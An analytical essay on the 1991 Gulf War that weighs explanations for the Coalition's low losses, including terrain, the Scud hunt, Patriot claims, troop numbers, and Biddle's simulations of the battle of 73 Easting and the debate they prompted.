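Against Iran, the Iraqi army had Soviet and French weapons and loans from its Gulf neighbours, and it fought many of its defensive battles behind marshes and water barriers. In 1991 it had to hold open desert without outside help, against an enemy that could choose when to attack. In *Governments, Societies, and Armed Forces*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McCausland (1999) calls the conflict largely a "war by appointment" and warns that no later war will wholly repeat its conditions. These conditions explain how the Coalition could fight the war it had planned, but most of them do not explain why so few of its soldiers died.

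### Open ground and bad weather

Flat, empty ground suits an army that can see further than its enemy. At 73 Easting, American gunners hit targets up to 2,000 metres away, and no woods or villages hid the Iraqi tanks. The desert also let VII Corps leave the roads and go round the Iraqi line.

If both sides can see equally far, however, open ground favours the defender, who can stay still and dig in while the attacker crosses it in full view. The Israeli army that attacked across the Sinai desert in 1967 and the British army that fought the Italians in the deserts of Egypt and Libya in 1940–41 both had loss rates at least ten times the Coalition's.

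Bad weather often reduced visibility in 1991. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), the region had one of its longest recent spells of bad weather between mid-January and the end of February. Iraqi troops also set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and the smoke darkened parts of the battlefield at midday. Poor visibility spoiled many bombing raids but increased the advantage of American tank crews with thermal sights. Most Marine tank crews could see no better through the smoke than the Iraqis, but these crews still had few losses.

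Biddle argues that the United States could win with equally low losses in other terrain if its opponent made as many mistakes. An army attacking at speed through mixed country, for example, needs great skill to avoid exposing itself to long-range weapons. But woods and towns would have hidden some of the Iraqi tanks whose crews had not dug in properly, so the desert probably made Iraqi mistakes more damaging.

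### The hunt for Scud launchers

Iraqi missile crews showed that forces could hide in the desert. During the war they fired 40 Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to GulfLINK (1996), the US Defense Department's website on the war. Iraqi engineers had doubled the missile's range to about 600 kilometres by cutting its payload from 800 kilograms to under 180 and adding about a tonne of fuel. The modified missiles were so inaccurate that at least half would land more than 2,000 metres from their aim point. Horner, the air commander, called the Scud "a lousy weapon". But Saddam Hussein hoped to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have driven Arab countries out of the Coalition, so Washington wanted the launches stopped.

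American planners hoped to destroy most of the missile threat on the first night by bombing about 28 fixed launchers in western Iraq. They assumed that the crews of any mobile launchers, large trucks that each carried and fired one missile, would follow the Soviet drill, which took several hours and gave off signals that aircraft could detect. Iraq never used the fixed launchers, and by the end of August 1990 it had probably moved most of the mobile ones from their bases to hiding places.

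The crews received their orders by landline or courier, so there were no radio messages to intercept. They drove to launch points that the Iraqis had surveyed in advance, set up much faster than Soviet crews did, fired mostly at night, and could drive away within minutes. The Iraqis also scattered decoys around the launch areas, and United Nations inspectors later could not tell the best of these from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

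A launcher driving at 30 miles an hour would cover five miles in ten minutes. It might then be anywhere in a circle of about 78 square miles, so aircrews who saw a launch had a large area to search.

Even when aircrews knew a launcher's exact location, they often could not find it. In a trial in late 1990, American crews with infrared sensors searched at night for a real Scud launcher. They knew its coordinates but could hardly find it, especially when the missile was lying flat. During the war, patrolling crews saw 42 launches but dropped bombs on a target in only eight of those cases.

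#### What the hunt achieved

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 flights against Scud targets. The Survey counts about 1,460 strikes, mainly because it leaves out some 1,000 patrols whose crews found no Scuds and bombed something else. Nearly half of the 1,460 strikes hit fixed launchers or places where a mobile launcher might hide, such as culverts and highway overpasses. Another 30 per cent hit missile factories and support sites. Only about 215 strikes, or 15 per cent, were against vehicles that pilots took for mobile launchers.

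According to Time, American commanders announced during the war that aircraft had knocked out 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq said it had lost none. Aircrews alone reported destroying about 80, although Iraq probably had no more than about 35. The Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the reported kills were decoys, tanker trucks and other objects, as GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* notes. Inspectors accounted for 19 launchers after the war. If Iraq had started with about 30, Coalition forces may have destroyed a few, or Iraq may have hidden some from the inspectors.

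The hunt for Scud launchers may have done more to stop crews from firing than to destroy launchers. GulfLINK credits it with cutting launches from about five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. The Survey found a smaller effect, with Iraq's weekly launch rate about 35 per cent lower than in 1988, when it fired Scuds at Iranian cities without facing such air attacks. Inspectors later verified the destruction of around 140 missiles, so Iraq had not run out, and fear of aircraft is a plausible reason for the decline.

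The missile crews had one large advantage over the Republican Guard, because they had to expose themselves only briefly and could then drive away, while a division blocking a road has to stay near it. The crews' methods would not have saved the Guard's tanks, but they show that control of the air over open desert did not guarantee finding a target, and that some Iraqi soldiers could hide, move and deceive very well.

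### How many Scuds the Patriot stopped

The Coalition's other defence against Scuds was the Patriot, an American anti-aircraft missile adapted to intercept ballistic missiles. A Patriot battery's radar tracked an incoming Scud, and its computer predicted where the Scud would fall. If that point was inside the defended area, the battery fired an interceptor, which exploded near the Scud and sprayed it with fragments. The fragments had to destroy the warhead, because a Scud with only its body damaged would keep falling with its warhead intact. The modified Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, so the battery might have to pick out the warhead from the debris.

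Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress, found that the evidence for the Patriot's success against Scuds was thin. The missile had looked almost infallible on television, and President Bush had praised it as such. In December 1991 the Army claimed success against more than 80 per cent of the Scuds that Patriots had engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 50 per cent over Israel. But it had radar printouts for only about a fifth of the warheads it claimed to have destroyed. The printouts showed that an interceptor's fuse had gone off at its target in just one case, and even that did not prove that the interceptor had destroyed the warhead.

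The Army also relied on reports of ground damage. In one engagement it cited a report of no damage, although American and Saudi officials had found debris from both missiles in a crater. A lack of damage was weak evidence anyway, because such an inaccurate missile could easily land on empty ground.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television recordings of Patriots engaging Scuds. He told Congress in April 1992 that the Patriot's success rate could be well under 10 per cent, and possibly zero. The Army argued that ordinary cameras could not reliably capture an interception. The objection is fair because a Scud falling at 1,700 metres a second moves more than 50 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. But such cameras can still record a warhead exploding on the ground, and Postol said some of the recordings showed this.

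The Army lowered its claims that month to about 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. Later in 1992 GAO found that only about 9 per cent of the engagements had the strongest evidence that a warhead was destroyed. That figure doesn't estimate the success rate, which is unknown, but it leaves little support for the wartime claims.

The deadliest Scud of the war hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 25 February, killing 28 Americans and injuring about 100. A Patriot battery should have intercepted it but never fired. GAO traced the failure to the battery's clock, which counted tenths of a second. The computer stored one tenth as a binary number with a tiny rounding error, which added up to about a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous running. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

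### How many Iraqis there were

The Americans overestimated Iraqi strength because they counted divisions, which Schwarzkopf and Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, preferred to counting men. Intelligence analysts assumed that a full division had 11,500 to 12,000 soldiers and put the total at about 540,000. But prisoners said that a full division had no more than 10,000 and that few divisions had arrived at full strength.

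The Survey assumed that 11 front-line divisions had 57 per cent of their estimated strength and the other 33 had 85 per cent, an average of 78 per cent. It also assumed that a fifth of the soldiers were on leave when the bombing began, which left about four-fifths of the force in place:

540,000 × 0.78 × 0.80 ≈ 336,000

When the ground war began, the Coalition's planners thought nearly 450,000 Iraqis remained. The Survey's estimate is 200,000 to 220,000, and a House Armed Services Committee study's is only 183,000. The committee's figure may be too low, because most of the prisoners' accounts it used came from the weakest divisions.

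Estimates of Iraqi tank numbers were more accurate. Analysts had expected 4,280, and CIA photographs taken just before the bombing showed 3,475. The percentages later given for tanks lost to bombing imply a total of about 3,850, so even the best counts may be off by a tenth. Almost all the missing tanks were from infantry divisions. The armoured and mechanised divisions, including those that later fought VII Corps, had nearly all their tanks.

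On 24 February the Coalition's 540,000 ground troops therefore outnumbered the Iraqis by about 2.5 to 1. The square-law model used earlier for the bombing gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Dividing the attacker's losses L by its numbers A gives its loss rate:

L / A ≈ (β / α) × ½ × (B / A)²

As before, B is the number of defenders, and β / α is the ratio of each defender's kill rate to each attacker's. A numerical advantage of 2.5 to 1 cuts the loss rate to about a sixth of what it would be with equal numbers. That could explain much of the difference between 1991 and earlier wars, but only if the Coalition also had this advantage in the hardest battles.

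Biddle says numbers could also matter because a small army may have too few troops to cover its front. This fits the Iraqi line on the border well. The division at its western end had deployed with only half its men, the lowest share the Survey found in any division.

#### Medina Ridge

On 27 February a brigade of the US 1st Armored Division attacked a brigade of the Republican Guard's Medina Division at Medina Ridge. The Iraqis held a front of less than 10 kilometres. Western armies normally give a brigade 10 to 20, so the defenders were not thinly spread. The two forces were about the same size, which most officers would consider very poor odds for an attacker. In about 40 minutes the Americans destroyed the Iraqi brigade's armour, with no American deaths in the attack.

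Suppose each side had 100 armoured vehicles. American losses in the model are then about 50 × β / α. To lose only one or two vehicles, each American vehicle would have had to destroy enemies 25 to 50 times as fast as each Iraqi one. Numerical superiority cannot explain that advantage. The Coalition's losses were also very low at Wadi al-Batin, where 41 American tanks attacked more than 150 Iraqi armoured vehicles.

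Medina Ridge is an imperfect test because comparing the two brigades leaves out the artillery and aircraft that supported the Americans. The Iraqis also had few reserves to send, since VII Corps was attacking the rest of the blocking force around the same time. The Coalition's larger numbers probably helped in both ways. But they did not put more American tanks on the ridge, and Biddle is right that Iraqi crews in a dense, prepared position should still have done some damage.

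### Six months to prepare

The Coalition was most vulnerable in August 1990, when its first troops reached Saudi Arabia. Schwarzkopf sent combat units ahead of most of their supply troops, so the first arrivals depended on what they had brought, Saudi help and equipment from ships loaded in advance. If Iraq had attacked, the plan was to fall back to enclaves around the ports and await reinforcement or evacuation. The danger receded only in mid-September, when Iraq replaced the tank units on the border with infantry and started building defences.

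After that the Coalition built up its forces without interference. About 95 per cent of what it needed went by sea, an average of 8,500 miles. In six months ships delivered 2.4 million tons, more than four times the cargo that crossed the English Channel for D-Day, according to McCausland. Saudi Arabia had modern ports and airfields but lacked railways to the front, so the Americans increased their fleet of heavy tank transporters from 112 in late September to 1,300, many of them from Eastern Europe.

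Without this build-up there would have been no left hook and probably no 38 days of bombing. Coalition troops also had months to rehearse their attacks, and they practised beach landings to make Saddam Hussein expect an invasion from the sea. Iraqi soldiers had the same months to prepare but used them badly, which is why the delay helped the Coalition as much as it did.

### Isolation and Saddam Hussein's choices

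Iraq had no ally to resupply it. The Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, supported the United Nations sanctions, and 165 ships from 19 countries helped enforce them. The embargo probably had little direct effect on the battles, since the army in Kuwait had enough fuel for a much longer ground war. Soviet cooperation mattered more because it let the United States and Britain move large forces from Germany without fearing an attack in Europe.

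Iraq also had no nuclear weapon, although it was closer to building one than the US government realised. The Survey reports that it had more than 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, about a third of what a bomb required. It was also starting up one enrichment plant and had nearly finished another, each able to produce 15 kilograms a year. Together, at full production, they could have made the rest in less than a year. Iraq did have chemical weapons but did not use them. According to the Survey, the most likely reason was fear of retaliation by the Coalition's three nuclear powers, but there were no Iraqi records available to confirm this.

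Saddam's decisions made Iraq's position worse. He did not attack Saudi Arabia in August 1990, when the Coalition had few troops there. Iraq was also short of troops in the Kuwait theatre partly because he kept much of his army out of the war. Jamieson reports that Schwarzkopf later wrote that the Iraqi forces which crushed the uprisings after the war included 24 divisions that had not fought the Coalition.

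Saddam's best-known mistake was to leave his western flank open. Iraq apparently expected the main attack to come up the coast or near the Wadi al-Batin, and it put its weakest divisions further west. By February this would have been hard to correct. Captured officers told interrogators that they could not have shifted their forces under air attack, even if they had known about the Coalition's move westwards.

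The open flank explains the left hook's speed better than it explains its low casualties. Biddle points out that the Republican Guard had taken up positions facing west before VII Corps arrived, so VII Corps's attacks on it were mostly frontal, against prepared defences and from the direction the Iraqis expected. The Marines also attacked head-on, and neither force had heavy losses.

### What a peer opponent would not allow

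An opponent with forces and industry comparable to those of the United States would be unlikely to let it build up its forces undisturbed for six months, and rivals have since planned to disrupt any similar build-up. Most ships bound for Saudi Arabia passed through the Mediterranean, the Suez Canal and the Red Sea. McCausland notes that mines or attacks along this route by countries friendly to Iraq would have forced the Coalition to organise convoys and slow the deployment, but no such attacks came.

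Saudi ports and airfields were within range of Iraq's Scuds, but the missiles were too inaccurate to do much harm to them. If half of a missile's shots land within a distance C of the aim point, the chance P that one shot lands within a distance r is:

P = 1 − 0.5^(r² / C²)

If half of Iraq's missiles landed within 2,000 metres of their aim point, each had about a one in 2,300 chance of landing within 50 metres of a particular crane or fuel tank. If Iraq had fired all 86 at that one target, the chance of a hit would have been about 4 per cent. Several countries now have missiles that would land within 50 metres at least half the time. The strike on Dhahran shows how much a single hit could matter, since it caused nearly a fifth of all American combat deaths.

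A peer would also have satellites or other means of seeing two corps move west, and could build or import replacements for its losses. It would probably have nuclear weapons too, so a government planning to destroy its army would have to consider whether the peer might use them if defeated. The terrain and the balance of numbers would depend more on where the war took place. A peer's troops might still be no better than the Republican Guard at digging in their tanks or warning one another of an attack.

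## How skill and technology combined: the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle argues that Coalition skill and technology each made the other far more effective. His most detailed evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when three troops (companies) of American cavalry destroyed a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Researchers recorded the battle in unusual detail, then simulated it on a computer without some of the possible causes of the outcome to see how American losses changed.

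### Three troops against a brigade

The 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of VII Corps to find the Republican Guard, hold it in place and let a heavier division through to attack. Around midday a scout helicopter found an outpost with a T-72, which showed that the Guard was near. This account comes from *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle 1992), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Biddle worked. The desert had so few landmarks that the Americans named places after the numbered north-south lines on their maps, known as eastings. They met the main Iraqi position close to line 73.

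The Iraqis there belonged to the 18th Brigade of the Tawakalna Division. They had arrived by an asphalt road missing from the Americans' maps, and they held a front of about 15 kilometres to protect the division's flank while it moved. The ground was one of the Iraqi army's training areas. They had 91 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and the three American cavalry troops had 65. By mid-afternoon a 40-mile-an-hour wind was filling the air with sand and rain, and neither planes nor helicopters could support the Americans.

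The three troops, Ghost, Eagle and Iron, fought almost separate battles. Ghost, in the north, halted about a kilometre from the Iraqi line and sent a platoon of tanks forward. Eagle, commanded by Captain McMaster, came under fire from infantry in a group of buildings, swung round them and met the main Iraqi line soon after 4.15 p.m. One of its tanks destroyed three vehicles with three shots in under ten seconds. By Biddle's count, Eagle's nine tanks and 12 Bradleys hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Iron followed more slowly in the south. The first few minutes seem to have decided the battle, although some fighting continued for six hours.

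Biddle puts Iraqi losses at 113 armoured vehicles and some 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew. Daniels and Petty (2012) write in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model* that the shot came from the 73 mm gun of an Iraqi infantry fighting vehicle. A neighbouring American troop mistakenly destroyed a second Bradley with an antitank missile, wounding three soldiers.

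The figure of 113 may be a little high, because aircraft had destroyed at least three of the Iraqi tanks before the cavalry arrived. Army analysts believed that aircraft had also destroyed every vehicle in one of the three Iraqi positions, but Christenson and Zirkle found no evidence for this.

### The rising price of mistakes

Armies have always made mistakes like the Republican Guard's. Biddle argues that the same mistake costs more when the enemy has better weapons.

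In March 1918 two British armies made serious errors in their defences, and German infantry broke through and advanced 40 miles. But the infantry's light machine guns had an effective range of less than 100 metres, and they could not destroy the whole Allied position. Germany suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties in the offensive. In 1967 Egyptian commanders deployed their forces badly and misjudged which ground tanks could cross. The Israelis had tanks that could hit targets at 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight and aircraft to bomb exposed forces, and they won within days. By 1991 an M1A1 could destroy a tank with its first shot at 3,000 metres, even at night, and helicopters carried missiles with a range of 5,000 metres.

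The same weapons achieve much less against troops who make few mistakes. If a defending tank stays below ground until its commander sees the enemy, the attacker loses almost all of its sighting advantage, which was about 1,600 metres in the sandstorm, however fast and accurately the attacker can fire.

The attackers also need skill, because a hidden soldier with an antitank rocket can destroy even a modern tank that drives past him. Very low losses therefore require advanced weapons, defenders who make mistakes, and attackers skilled enough to exploit those mistakes. In Biddle's view, new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little in battles between equally skilled ones.

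#### Whether separate causes could add up

Biddle uses a rough comparison to test the alternative explanation that several ordinary causes simply added up. In 1967 Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, or 13 for every 100 of their own. In 1991 the Iraqi units known to have resisted VII Corps had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles left after the bombing, but the Coalition lost only about 40 armoured vehicles in combat, or three for every 100. The bombing cannot explain this difference, because the calculation leaves out the vehicles it destroyed. American tank technology, Coalition numbers and the weaknesses of Iraqi troops would together have had to make each surviving vehicle only a quarter as effective as an Arab tank in 1967. If all 4,100 surviving Iraqi vehicles fought, the figure falls to about one-fourteenth.

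A factor of 14 would be hard to explain without an interaction, but three unrelated causes that each cut Iraqi effectiveness by 37 per cent would produce a factor of four, since 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.25. Biddle accepts that he cannot entirely rule out an explanation of this kind, so his case for an interaction depends heavily on the computer simulations.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

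After the war, the Institute for Defense Analyses sent a team to study the battlefield. According to Defense Media Network, the team interviewed every available soldier who had fought there, mapped every Iraqi wreck and retraced the movements of each American vehicle. The team then re-created the battle on SIMNET, a network of cheap crew simulators that used arcade-game technology and shared one digital landscape. Soldiers who had fought in the battle watched the re-creation and helped correct it.

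SIMNET was good for replaying the battle but slow for rerunning it with changes. Christenson and Zirkle therefore rebuilt the battle in Janus, an Army simulation that represents each tank, vehicle and infantry team separately. Janus calculates which enemies each one can see and shoot at, and uses chance to determine whether a shot hits and destroys its target, so the results vary a little from run to run.

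Researchers rebuilt the battle in Janus, a computer combat simulation. They entered by hand the recorded route and timing of each American vehicle and the position of each Iraqi one, to within about five metres. They also added 147 Iraqi soldiers on foot, and 21 empty sand mounds because the Americans had fired at mounds with nothing behind them. Their version of Janus could not run the Army's settings for a sandstorm, so they imitated the storm by limiting the range of ordinary sights to 400 metres and setting the range of thermal sights to about what it had been in the battle.

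Christenson and Zirkle had expected to adjust the simulation, because they thought it would show too many American losses. The first results, averaged over three runs, were already close to the real ones. They then made some changes of their own:

- Turning all the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made almost no difference.
- In clear weather, with the same tactics on both sides, the Americans lost about one vehicle for each Iraqi one.
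- When the Iraqis also had thermal sights, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for each Iraqi one.
- With thermal sights and their vehicles facing the attack, the Iraqis destroyed about 65 of 67 American vehicles.

Christenson and Zirkle concluded that American sights affected the simulated result more than anything else they tested. In their simulations, turning the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack helped very little unless the crews could also see as far as the Americans.

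#### What Biddle changed

Biddle used the same reconstruction to vary skill as well as technology. His base case kept two of the Iraqis' real mistakes, placing their tanks behind sand mounds and having outposts that gave no warning. He corrected the first by putting each tank on a sunken ramp of the kind Western crews dig, and the second by giving the Iraqis working observation posts.

He also removed American technology in some runs. Coalition control of the air mattered in the simulation because it had frightened many Iraqi crews out of their tanks, so without it more tanks had crews ready to fire.

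The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle. These are their simulated losses:

| What Biddle changed | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | 2 |
| Iraqi tanks properly dug in | 5 |
| Iraqi crews warned | about 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in and crews warned | almost 50 |
| No American thermal sights | 16 |
| No thermal sights, Iraqi crews warned | 39 |
| No thermal sights and no air supremacy | 40 |
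| American advance strung out | more than 25 |

In the last simulated case, the regiment advanced in nine lines, each one platoon wide and three kilometres behind the one ahead, so it was about 30 kilometres deep. In the real battle, each troop had kept within a depth of 1,500 metres. The simulated Americans still had their thermal sights, and the Iraqis still made both mistakes. But the American tanks arrived a few at a time and could not destroy enough of the defenders before coming into view.

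#### Why the corrections do not add up

If the two Iraqi mistakes had separate effects, correcting both would cost the Americans about as much as the two corrections cost them individually. Digging in the tanks added three losses, and warning the crews added none. Both together should have added three, but they added about 48. Let p be 1 if the tanks are dug in and 0 if not, and let w be 1 if the crews have warning and 0 if not. The American losses L are then roughly:

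L ≈ 2 + 3p + 0w + 45pw

The last term, the interaction effect, accounts for nearly all of the increase. Multiplying the separate effects instead of adding them would still predict only five losses, because digging in alone multiplied losses by 2.5 and warning alone left them unchanged.

Leaving tanks above ground or failing to warn their crews was enough by itself to ruin the Iraqi defence, because American weapons let the attackers exploit either mistake. Crews who had warning were ready to fight, but if their tanks were above ground, the Americans destroyed them from farther away than the Iraqis could see. Dug-in tanks were harder to see, but when their crews had no warning, many were empty or undermanned when the Americans reached them.

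Thermal sights also mattered more in some runs than in others. Without them, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and 37 more when the Iraqi crews had warning. Two runs had similar losses, 39 and 40, probably because the Iraqi crews were in their tanks in both. In one they had been warned, and in the other they had no reason to fear aircraft.

Biddle did not simulate a well-prepared Iraqi defence against Americans without thermal sights or air supremacy. His simulations therefore show that technology did not protect the Americans from a skilled defender, but they do not show how much worse the Americans would have done without it. His theory predicts that removing thermal sights would have made little difference, since they cannot find hidden tanks.

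### How far to trust the numbers

Simulated crews in Janus perform to American standards unless the operator enters a mistake. Biddle entered only two, so even in his base case the Iraqis shot, maintained their vehicles and coordinated their fire much better than the real ones did. The run with almost 50 American losses therefore shows what something close to an American unit might have achieved with Iraqi equipment, as Biddle says, rather than what the Guard would have achieved by digging in and posting better lookouts.

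The same assumption weakens the runs without American technology, which Biddle uses as evidence that superior skill alone could not have kept losses so low. The Iraqis in those runs made two mistakes, but their gunnery was as good as the Americans'. Gunners as poor as those at Wadi al-Batin would probably have destroyed far fewer than 16 or 40 vehicles. The simulations are therefore good evidence that technology alone was not enough, but much weaker evidence that skill alone was not enough.

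The Americans in the simulation also could not change their plan. Biddle kept their historical routes in every run, and delayed some of the vehicles only in the run with the strung-out advance. He defends this by citing McMaster, who said his plan of manoeuvre would have been the same in each case. That is plausible for the first few minutes, since the Americans did not know what was in front of them. But a commander who had lost 15 of 68 vehicles would surely have halted and called for artillery, because his regiment had orders to find the Guard and another division was coming up behind to attack it. The figure of almost 50 is probably too high for a skilled attacker who can react, although soldiers would also have died in a later attack on the same position.

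#### Dug-in tanks and false targets

The Army ran its own version of the simulation, in which better Iraqi positions had much less effect. Its analysts assumed that the Iraqi tanks were dug in with their turrets always showing, whereas Biddle's tanks stayed completely hidden until a target appeared. The Army's results were close to those of Biddle's runs with only one Iraqi mistake corrected. This fits his explanation, because a thermal sight can detect an exposed turret at long range. But it also means that the heavy American losses in his simulation depend on a demanding drill, which many armies that dig in their tanks might not carry out under fire.

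Some details of the reconstruction were wrong even where the result was right. The simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds on average, compared with 125 in the real battle. Christenson and Zirkle had no data on the depleted-uranium shells the Americans used, and believed their figures for hits and kills were too low. Their simulated tanks also fired at empty mounds and at trucks and other minor targets. The 400-metre limit on Iraqi sights may have helped the simulated Americans, since soldiers could see about 900 metres with the naked eye, according to other accounts. If so, real Iraqi crews would have had more time to fire back than simulated ones.

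#### A second model

Daniels and Petty modelled parts of the battle in 2012. Their first versions produced far more American losses than had occurred, which they say is usual for combat models of 73 Easting. To bring the results closer to history, they cut the T-72's chance of hitting to a tenth of its initial value and that of the Iraqi infantry fighting vehicle's gun to a quarter. They justified these cuts by citing the Iraqis' poor training.

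Another cause was probably their treatment of the storm. They limited both sides' sights to 1,000 metres, including the American thermal sights, which removed the Americans' range advantage. Christenson and Zirkle had also found heavy American losses when both sides could see equally far. The two models came close to the real result in different ways, one through longer American sighting ranges and the other through worse Iraqi gunnery. The real battle had both conditions, so matching its result cannot show how much each contributed.

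Biddle's main finding, that one serious mistake can waste the benefit of correcting another, follows from the way tanks find and hit one another and does not depend on these details. The exact loss figures are much less reliable, and a difference as small as that between two and five vehicles may be due to chance.

### Skilled defenders in the Mojave Desert

Mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center test Biddle's theory without relying on Janus. The resident force there usually beat units with M1A1s. Biddle cites a 1992 article in the Army magazine *Armor* by Lieutenant John Nagl about a tank task force that had won in Iraq and was then badly beaten at the training centre. Its soldiers had combat experience, and poor equipment or training does not easily explain their defeat. The obvious difference was the quality of the opponent, although the exercises also favoured the resident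 force in other ways.

The comparison supports the simulated result for a prepared and warned defence, but winning a mock battle is a different measure from the loss rate. A unit can fail to take a position without losing most of its vehicles, or take it with very heavy losses. The training centre results are therefore good evidence that skill can cancel much of a lead in technology, but they don't show how many Coalition soldiers would have died against a more skilled Iraqi army.

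### Press and overdetermination

In 1997 the journal *International Security* published three critical responses to Biddle's article. Biddle had argued that the result required the combination of the Coalition's technology and skill, but Press argued that either alone would have been enough.

Biddle replied that Press had again explained the one-sided victory but not the low losses. If skill alone could produce a loss rate as low as the Coalition's, it should have done so in earlier wars between skilled and unskilled armies. But the Israelis in 1967 and the British Royal Marines who fought Argentine conscripts in the Falkland Islands in 1982 both had loss rates at least ten times the Coalition's.

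The Gulf War cannot test the rest of Press's argument because it included no battle in which the Coalition had its advanced weapons but faced a skilled defender. At Wadi al-Batin, Press's example, the Iraqis did little well apart from choosing their position. The evidence that technology alone would have failed therefore comes from mock battles and simulations. It supports Biddle's claim, but it is weaker than the historical evidence that skill alone would have failed.

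Their disagreement also concerns how to measure a lead in technology. By Biddle's account, Press thinks that only the difference between the two sides matters, so that having twice the enemy's range is worth the same at any distance. Biddle thinks that the general level of technology matters too. A range of 100 yards against 50 gives the attacker a few seconds, while 3,000 metres against 1,500 gives him several minutes in which to destroy exposed vehicles. (At the 20 kilometres an hour used earlier for tanks, closing a gap of 1,500 metres takes four and a half minutes.)

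Press also concluded that the United States would win future wars easily if it was ahead in either skill or technology and at least equal in the other. Biddle answered with the example of the German storm troops of March 1918, who were more skilled than the British and had at least equal equipment. Their loss rate was still at least ten times Israel's in 1967 and at least a hundred times the Coalition's in 1991. This is a strong objection if Press meant winning with very few losses, but a weaker one if he meant only winning, although Germany did not win that war either.

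The Coalition had so many advantages that it would still have won without several of them, so its victory was overdetermined. Its low losses were overdetermined only in a narrower sense. Given American weapons and skill, the Iraqis made more mistakes than were needed to keep those losses low.

### Situation awareness and the charge of thin evidence

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, the second set of critics, objected that Biddle's analysis rested "almost entirely" on a computer reconstruction of one brief battle and neglected air power. Their own explanation combined situation awareness, meaning how well each side knew what was happening around it, with friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war.

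Biddle replied that the simulations take up eight of his article's 40 pages, and that most of it tests other explanations against the record of the whole war, for example by comparing the Marines with the Army and the Guard with the border infantry. This answers part of the criticism, but those comparisons mainly show that no single cause is enough. The evidence for a strong interaction between skill and technology still comes mostly from one simulated battle and from the training centre.

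Keaney, the third critic, made the related objection that other American units would have overrun the Iraqi brigade even if it had beaten the cavalry. Biddle pointed out that the cavalry would still have lost vehicles and crews.

Mahnken and Watts claimed that bombing had "blinded" the Iraqi army and that the units which survived to fight were irrelevant to the outcome. Biddle replied, much as he had to Keaney, that the force in VII Corps's path was too large to dismiss. That force had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles, while Israel's whole army had only about 1,000 tanks in 1967. He added that bombing could not explain the Iraqis' lack of skill, because they had fought little better against Iran, when they faced no comparable bombing.

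Mahnken and Watts used the battles of Khafji and Burqan as case studies to support their situation awareness explanation. Iraqi attacks surprised the Coalition in both battles, but the Coalition still defeated them and inflicted heavy losses. Biddle says that this looks like evidence against the explanation, and that Mahnken and Watts never define situation awareness clearly enough to say what result would prove them wrong.

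The simulations support the situation-awareness explanation better than its proponents' own examples do. Thermal sights, hidden tanks and working outposts all affect how early each side knows where the other is, and changing these produced the largest differences in American losses. Biddle accepts that accurate perception of the battlefield matters, but sees it as a result of combining skilled people with the right equipment. On that reading, situation awareness describes how skill and technology interact, while equipment and skill still explain why the Americans had so much more of it than the Iraqis.

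Mahnken and Watts also said, as Biddle himself had written, that his account could not exclude a future revolution in military affairs. Their disagreement with him was about the burden of proof. Biddle thought that people who predicted radical change should have to provide evidence for it, and that the Gulf War was weaker evidence than they believed.

### The modern system

Biddle's 1996 article describes what the Iraqis did wrong. His book *Military Power* (2004) adds a general account of how a competent army fights, a method he calls the modern system of force employment. He argues that armies developed it in the last years of the First World War, when machine guns and artillery had made moving in the open almost suicidal.

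The parts of the modern system depend on one another. Soldiers spread out and use cover so that one shell cannot kill many of them. But small, scattered groups cannot overwhelm defenders by numbers, so other troops and artillery must fire on the defenders to keep them under cover while the groups move. Each group faces different terrain, so junior leaders must choose their own routes instead of waiting for orders. Defenders also use cover and hide their positions. They keep only part of their force at the front, with more troops behind it and reserves to block an enemy who breaks through.

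An army that does all this exposes few targets, so better weapons hurt it only a little. For an army that does not, each increase in range and accuracy makes more of its troops easy to destroy. Biddle illustrates this partly with Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British and Canadian tanks attacked German defences arranged in depth. According to his earlier article, about 230 German tanks faced the attack, and the attackers lost about 500 tanks. The Germans were outnumbered, as the Iraqis were in 1991, but their positions and reserves were effective.

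The same ideas fit the runs of the 73 Easting simulation. Tanks on ramps used cover and concealment, and outposts gave the main position time to react. When the Americans were strung out, their small units could no longer work together to protect one another. American losses were low because a modern-system army attacked one that had modern weapons but used few modern methods.

Such a theory would be circular if the only evidence that an army lacked skill were its defeat. Biddle largely avoids this problem for 1991, because sand mounds, silent outposts and missing minefields can be observed without knowing who won. Skill is harder to separate from technology over longer periods. Rich armies with good training often have good equipment too, and advanced weapons may be of little use to an army that cannot train crews for them. Statistical comparisons between wars may therefore attribute to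 one factor effects that come partly from the other.

Most armies know these methods, and manuals describing them are easy to obtain. But the modern system requires extensive training and trusted junior leaders, and a ruler who fears a coup has reasons to avoid both. Saddam Hussein could buy T-72s without giving junior officers more authority, but he could not build an effective defence without doing so.

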